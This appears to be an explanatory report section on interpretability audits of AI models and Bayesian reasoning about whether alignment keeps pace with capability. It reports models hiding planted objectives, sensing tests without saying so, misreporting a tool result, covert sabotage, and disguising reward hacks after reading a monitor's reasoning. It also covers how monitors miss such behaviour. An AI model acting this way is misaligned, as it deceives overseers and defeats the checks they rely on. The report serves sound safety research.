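The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts, such as passages for the target model to continue, without looking inside the target. The most successful version raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or couldn't separate from the noise, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the tool's results were wrong.

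The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. *How to train your model organism* likewise finds that audit results correlate with measures of how realistic a model with planted behaviour is. Audits of such models therefore have the same weakness as model diffs tested on narrowly trained models.

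A model's unspoken beliefs are especially hard to verify. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models afterwards whether they had been in a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of spontaneous remarks about testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* as a reason not to rely on what models say.

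Researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning, which left the symbol as a label for each answer. When told in the prompt that the conversation was an evaluation, the model added the symbol to 94.3% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, up from 5.0%.

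Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes, 22 readouts from a tool that translates activations into likely words, and **activation oracles**, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these predicted the symbol reliably.

The poor results may not be entirely due to flaws in the tools. The researchers built them on the original model, and the later training may have shifted the representations they depend on. Exam-style questions also seem to be the symbol's main trigger, since without the added statement it appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions but on few HarmBench requests. A probe could therefore detect suspicion of a safety test well and still fail to predict the symbol.

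### Turning activations into text

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary English. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in May 2026, in a paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it.
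- The **reconstructor** reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

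If the average squared distance from the mean is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives a score of 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial style, and the score reached 0.6 to 0.8.

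Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned that language long before the answer began, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

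In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it relied on an answer it had worked out before using the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

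The researchers also looked for unspoken test awareness. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, this method flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The percentages are useful for comparing settings but don't show how strongly the model suspected a test. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, more responses openly mentioned a test than the method flagged, probably because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

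Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations described anything that affected behaviour by editing them. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its prompt revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random direction, and it never gave a non-numeric answer. A similar attempt to make a poem rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" worked only about half the time and sometimes produced strange text.

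### Results on a planted objective

The main auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents describing 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate, then trained it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that these known flaws explained the model's odd behaviour.

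Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without them won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

This is a clear improvement, though agents with NLAs still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The result also depended on choosing the right layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, NLAs did not help because the search usually found the answer almost immediately.

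### What NLA explanations get wrong

NLA explanations often include invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer may name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

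In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well one published NLA captures themes compared with details, using its own reconstructor to rank explanations. The reconstructor ranked the correct explanation above one for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with a single false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result could easily be chance. Dingeto changed specific claims in another NLA's explanations and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that do matter.

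More training doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training added more unsupported details even as the explanations became more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy in a short final stage of training, but when they rewarded it throughout training, the explanations became vague.

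Errors are hardest to catch in measurements of what the model believes, because there is no text to check them against. Anthropic found that its measure of test awareness rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing the measure on an exam question pasted in by a real user with the measure on an evaluation disguised as an ordinary request.

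### Do these tools help explain ordinary behaviour?

The planted-model tests don't show whether interpretability tools help with behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from models and found their causes by editing prompts. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

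They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to sparse autoencoders, NLAs or activation oracles than with the transcript alone. The same was true for two target models and with predictors from two other developers. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered.

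This result is serious evidence against the practical value of sparse autoencoders, which was already in doubt. In earlier work on the planted Haiku model, they helped auditors only when researchers had trained them on data that included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may then have acted as an elaborate search tool for that data. However, Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor steer or ablate anything, and sparse autoencoders have some of their best results in interventions. They also need little enough compute to monitor large amounts of training, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and their output leaves less room for invented details than an NLA's.

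In their review, Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard for understanding a network. It requires using knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. They conclude that interpretability research is still far from most of its goals. If its tools cannot yet predict the effect of a prompt edit better than a careful reader can, they cannot guarantee that a model is free of hidden objectives.

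### Checks in order of cost

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. **Compare with the text alone.** If a classifier or a language model can do as well from the prompt or transcript, the internal reading has added little.
2. **Change the inputs.** Test the reading on new kinds of prompt that separate the label from its likeliest rival, and refit probes for each snapshot.
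3. **Edit the prompt.** If the reading implies a cause, remove that cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at roughly $1 to $2 per behaviour.
4. **Intervene with controls.** Compare the effect with that of random directions and of directions with similar variance, and measure fluency and general ability.
5. **Predict a specific change.** Before intervening, write down what the model should do instead, as in the Texas experiment.
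6. **Use a second method.** Look for the same finding in the training data or with a differently built tool. Training an NLA can be costly: the reinforcement learning stage for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.
7. **Plant the property.** Train several copies of the model to have it, using different methods, and see whether the measurement finds it in each.

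## How far such evidence can confirm or refute the claim

An internal measurement can make the claim that alignment keeps pace with capability more or less probable, but it cannot yet settle it. How far a reading should change someone's mind depends on the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of that reading if alignment keeps pace divided by its probability if alignment falls behind. For most internal indicators this ratio is probably close to 1, because either hypothesis could explain most of the readings.

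### Weighing a reading

The calculation has two steps:

likelihood ratio = P(reading, if alignment keeps pace) / P(reading, if alignment falls behind)

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose that in some family of models, the number of refusal directions grows as fast as the number of arithmetic directions, and that this result has a probability of 0.6 if alignment keeps pace and 0.4 if it falls behind. These figures, like those in this section's other examples, are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that alignment keeps pace at 60%. If the number of refusal directions had grown more slowly, they should have put it at 40%.

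An indicator reading can fit a claim very well and still be weak evidence for it. The probability that a new model refuses nearly every blatantly harmful request might be 0.95 if alignment keeps pace and 0.9 if it doesn't, since both sides expect good behaviour in tests. Seeing such refusals would raise a 50% credence that alignment keeps pace to only about 51%.

How likely someone should think it is that alignment keeps pace also depends on what they believed before seeing the evidence. After the reading with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a pessimist who gave alignment a 10% chance of keeping pace should raise that to 14%, and an optimist who gave it 90% should raise that to 93%. The gap between them narrows only from 80 points to 79.

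Three such readings multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 77%. Eight would raise it above 95%. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent, which they are not if they share models, data and method.

To see how much this matters, it helps to ask where a figure like 0.6 might come from. Imagine an ideal test that comes out favourably 90% of the time if alignment keeps pace and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A real indicator matches this ideal only if it measures what researchers think it does, and if the bridging assumption that connects it to new situations is true. Give each of these an even chance, so that both hold a quarter of the time. Otherwise the result is a coin flip. The probabilities of a favourable reading are then

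- if alignment keeps pace: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6
- if alignment falls behind: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4

Now take three readings made with the same method on closely related models. Either both conditions hold for all three readings or they fail for all three. If they fail, one quirk of the training data may push every reading the same way, so there is one coin flip and not three. The probabilities of three favourable readings are

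- if alignment keeps pace: 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.56
- if alignment falls behind: 0.25 × 0.1³ + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.38

If the three readings are fully dependent, the likelihood ratio is still about 1.5, so even odds move only to 60% and the second and third readings add nothing. Most real cases fall between 60% and the 77% that three independent readings would give, but using different indicators doesn't guarantee independence. If a developer varies the wording of refusals, for example, the number of refusal directions may rise in every model trained on that data, and any other indicator that depends on how refusals begin may rise with it. A result from a second laboratory, using another family of models and another method, would add more than several further measurements of Qwen.

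### Do today's models say anything about later ones?

All of this assumes that someone can say how probable each reading is under each view. The blog post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that to form a likelihood ratio, a person must first understand each hypothesis well enough to imagine living in a world where it is true. That is difficult for the thesis, because Soares expects alignment to fail when some system's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training but doesn't specify what the activations of earlier systems should look like. If they would look the same whether or not the thesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and readings from current models are not evidence for or against it.

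Yudkowsky defends a position close to this with a parable in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme tells people to ignore theory and look at the facts: every investor so far has received back 144% of their money after two years. The spokesperson says that anyone who expects a different future must be relying on elaborate theories about the founder's hidden motives and finances. The facts are true, but a fraud pays its early investors just as an honest fund does, so investors can't use the payments to tell the two apart.

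This point about likelihood ratios is correct and applies to much of the behavioural evidence, but it applies less well to internal evidence. An auditor who reads the fund's accounts can tell a fraud from an honest business while the payments are still arriving, and internal indicators are an attempt to inspect a model in a similar way. A defender of the thesis can answer that a fraud is already present in the accounts, whereas a model's motives may change later, as it learns on its own and acquires new concepts, which is Byrnes's version of the worry. No inspection today could rule out such a change, although one might show whether motives had shifted during the learning that models already do.

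Opponents object that this position predicts too little. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists, and call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They point out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The systems could be hiding their motives, but they compare this to the possibility that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison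 everybody, which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp jump. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can notice and correct problems. If they are right, today's measurements are the start of a series that researchers can extend.

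The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of colleagues and know that poisoners are rare. How reassuring a clean record is depends on whether a badly motivated system could have kept it clean. Anthropic argues that its earlier models were too poor at concealment to have hidden dangerous goals across so much use, which makes their clean record informative. But models are getting better at concealment. On SHADE-Arena, the test of covert sabotage, earlier models that reasoned at length almost never completed the harmful task unnoticed, while Claude Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. That rate is still low, but as it rises, a model with bad goals becomes more likely to keep a clean record, so a clean record becomes weaker evidence of good goals.

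One version of the thesis confidently predicts a break but allows nothing beforehand to count against it, so the charge that it has little content seems fair. That version can't be tested now but could still be true, though confidence in it has to come entirely from theoretical argument. Its defenders can't cite the fragile refusals of current models as support, because measurements that are weak evidence against a future break are also weak evidence for one. A more modest version, in which the gap widens gradually as models improve, makes predictions that researchers can check now.

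Readers can give the evidence partial weight, depending on how likely they think it is that a jump in capability will make it irrelevant. Suppose three independent readings have brought someone to 77% confidence that models like today's are aligned. They think there is an even chance that a jump will make the readings irrelevant, and in that case they would give alignment only a 10% chance. Their overall probability of alignment is 0.5 × 77% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 44%. Someone who agrees about every measurement and about the chance of a jump, but would give alignment an even chance after one, ends up at about 64%.

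### Whether evidence has to be behavioural

Researchers also disagree about what kind of evidence would persuade anyone to act. Ryan Greenblatt takes one side in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. He works at Redwood Research, which studies how to stay safe from AI systems that may be working against their developers. He imagines a tool that uses a model's internals to answer questions honestly about what the model's actions will lead to. The tool reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how, even after someone explains it to them. Greenblatt doubts that this would lead a company to withdraw the model, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. He expects the same of a deception probe that becomes suspiciously active when the model gets a fake chance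 to escape. He argues that evidence can justify expensive action only if it rests at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes a claim about persuasion. One commenter pointed out that this says little about how strong the evidence is, since evidence that won't convince the public can still help people who are trying to have correct beliefs. Another commenter compared internal readings to an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes act on an abnormal EEG in a patient with no symptoms, because certain patterns have proved to be early warnings. Similarly, if a probe had reliably matched visible deception in today's models, people might trust it enough to act on it alone in later ones.

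Doctors have records of what later happened to many patients, whereas researchers have mostly tested their probes on models with planted behaviours. Greenblatt accepts that matching an internal signal to known misbehaviour would make later signals more convincing, but thinks the gain might be small unless such matches were made many times with misalignment in production models.

Even evidence from a model's behaviour doesn't always sway people. In the same discussion, one participant said that the news of Google's Gemini telling a user to kill himself had little effect. Another replied that policy people in Europe cite the incident when they argue for holding AI providers accountable.

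The case for examining a model's internals starts from the limits of behavioural evidence. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* recommends searching hard, before release, for inputs that make a model do something very bad, as part of a larger plan. But it argues that a failed search is unlikely to be strong evidence that the model isn't scheming, which means deliberately working to subvert its developers' safety measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that developers can currently discover jailbreaks only by stumbling on them, whereas if they could see inside a model they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Greenblatt interprets Amodei as hoping that detailed analysis of a model's circuits will supply definitive evidence of scheming, and disagrees that it will.

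The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because internal evidence can lead to behavioural evidence. In image recognition, researchers studied what a network's internal units responded to and predicted that it would mistake a whale for a shark if they pasted a baseball onto the picture. Anyone could then check the result by looking at it. Greenblatt agrees that this is one of the best uses of internal methods, but warns that a search which pushes hard enough may make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence can also help explain bad behaviour already observed, for example by indicating whether apparent sabotage was a mistake or part of a plan.

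In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda doesn't expect current research, on internals or anything else, to produce a highly reliable way of checking superintelligent systems. He leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so he has little reason to understate what the field can do. He recommends combining several imperfect methods. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cites Anthropic's steering of test awareness in Claude Sonnet as an example of a simple internal method that proved useful.

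When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, its main protection against a model that behaves well only in tests was monitored use by its own staff outside tests. It relied second on steering, which suppressed the model's representations of being tested. This made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic counts this as some reassurance, but it has no direct evidence that the steering would expose misbehaviour of that kind if it existed.

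Both camps mainly argue about whether a particular model has bad motives. The thesis is about whether the gap between capability and alignment widens, so finding that one model is scheming or honest would neither confirm nor refute it.

### Why the two verdicts are not equally hard to reach

Finding a problem can be much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose an internal search detects a hidden bad motive in 15% of the models that have one, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's best-equipped auditing agents found a planted objective without access to the training data. Suppose it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the models that don't. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a motive, an alarm should raise that estimate to 94%, while the absence of an alarm should lower it only to 46%.

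The first of those numbers depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the search raised false alarms in 10% of sound models, an alarm would raise a 50% probability that a model is unsound to only 60%. That rate is unknown for production models because nobody knows which of them are sound.

The more problems a monitor catches, the stronger the evidence when it raises no alarm. Anthropic tested a key part of the system that monitors its training transcripts and found that it caught about 90% of a set of known reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. With that detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the absence of an alarm would lower a 50% probability of a hack to about 9%. But when Claude Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds to disguise the hacks and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of them dropped below the threshold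 for a severe issue.

An audit that finds no problems is weakest as evidence against the kind of failure that the thesis describes. Anthropic distinguishes **coherent misalignment**, where one consistently misaligned character underlies most of a model's behavior, from **context-dependent misalignment**, where the model is sound in nearly all situations and misbehaves in a few. An audit is more likely to find the coherent kind because more inputs bring it out. Values that fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations would look more like context-dependent misalignment, at least at first, and an audit made up of familiar situations would miss them.

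Developers can add to the imbalance by training towards an indicator. If they reworded refusals until the count of refusal directions rose, a high count might have a probability of 0.95 if alignment keeps pace and 0.9 if it doesn't, so it would be almost no evidence either way. A low count would then have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1, which favours the view that alignment isn't keeping pace by two to one. Anthropic tries to protect its measurements by treating its audits and monitoring as a held-out test. When these reveal a problem, its researchers build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it, check their fixes against that evaluation, and train on data distinct from both. The separation was imperfect, because a technical error let the code that assigns rewards see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes.

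The strongest internal evidence against the thesis would be that a model's existing refusal features also govern powerful skills it learned later, without further safety data, and do so as well in large models as in small ones. The result for large models would be surprising if alignment were falling behind. Researchers can run this experiment now in open models with a few billion parameters, but they can't test whether the result would hold after a capability jump that hasn't happened yet.

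Some behavioural evidence points to the same conclusion. After early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules during internal use, Anthropic added training environments that penalized such conduct. It deliberately made these environments unlike its evaluations and didn't try to imitate the complex settings where the worst incidents had occurred. Any improvement in those settings must therefore have come from generalization. But the incidents were already rare, so a period without them is only modest evidence, and the account comes from Anthropic itself.

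The strongest evidence for the thesis would be good behaviour that depends more on something shallow in each successive generation of models. For example, suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested might increase misconduct more in each generation while leaving mathematical ability intact. Anthropic has the models and tools to look for this pattern, but its published results don't show it, and the methods behind them have changed over time. Even a clean result would not show whether capability or the training recipe was responsible.

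### Acting on an adverse reading

An indicator reading can justify an inexpensive precaution even if it is too weak to settle whether alignment is keeping pace with capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its new model has a serious problem, which would cause a loss of 20 units if left unaddressed. Extra monitoring would prevent the loss and costs 1 unit, so it is worth buying if the chance is above 5%. Delaying the release would also prevent the loss but costs 10 units, so it is worth doing only above 50%. An adverse reading with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the chance from 4% to just under 6%, so the developer should buy the monitoring and go ahead with the release.

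Greenblatt's list of uses for internal evidence fits this pattern. Staff who find a reading convincing can supervise the model more closely before everyone else agrees. Researchers can use a detector to test ways of preventing the problem, if the detector is robust enough for that use. A company can also commit in advance to a response, perhaps in a legally binding contract, which Greenblatt describes as a kind of bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Agreeing on the terms beforehand matters because an ambiguous reading is easy to explain away once a release date is near.

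Developers should first repeat an adverse reading with a different method, then look for behaviour that it predicts. For example, if a model's refusals seem not to cover a new skill, testers can ask it for harmful things that require the skill. If it complies, the developer has evidence that anyone can follow, and can much more easily defend stronger measures such as withholding the skill or the model. If it refuses, the reading may have been wrong or the tests too easy, and monitoring that skill more closely is a reasonable compromise while researchers find out.

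A regulator normally has no access to the weights and depends on the developer's choice of what to measure. It could usefully require developers to register their measurements and thresholds before training ends, report the same measurements for the previous model, and let outside researchers repeat a sample of them. It could also ask which measurements the developer had trained against. It shouldn't require a minimum number of refusal directions or a minimum response depth, because developers could meet either target by rewriting their training data. An adverse result could trigger an independent behavioural investigation, but a favourable one shouldn't allow a developer to relax its safeguards until somebody has shown how often the method misses real problems.
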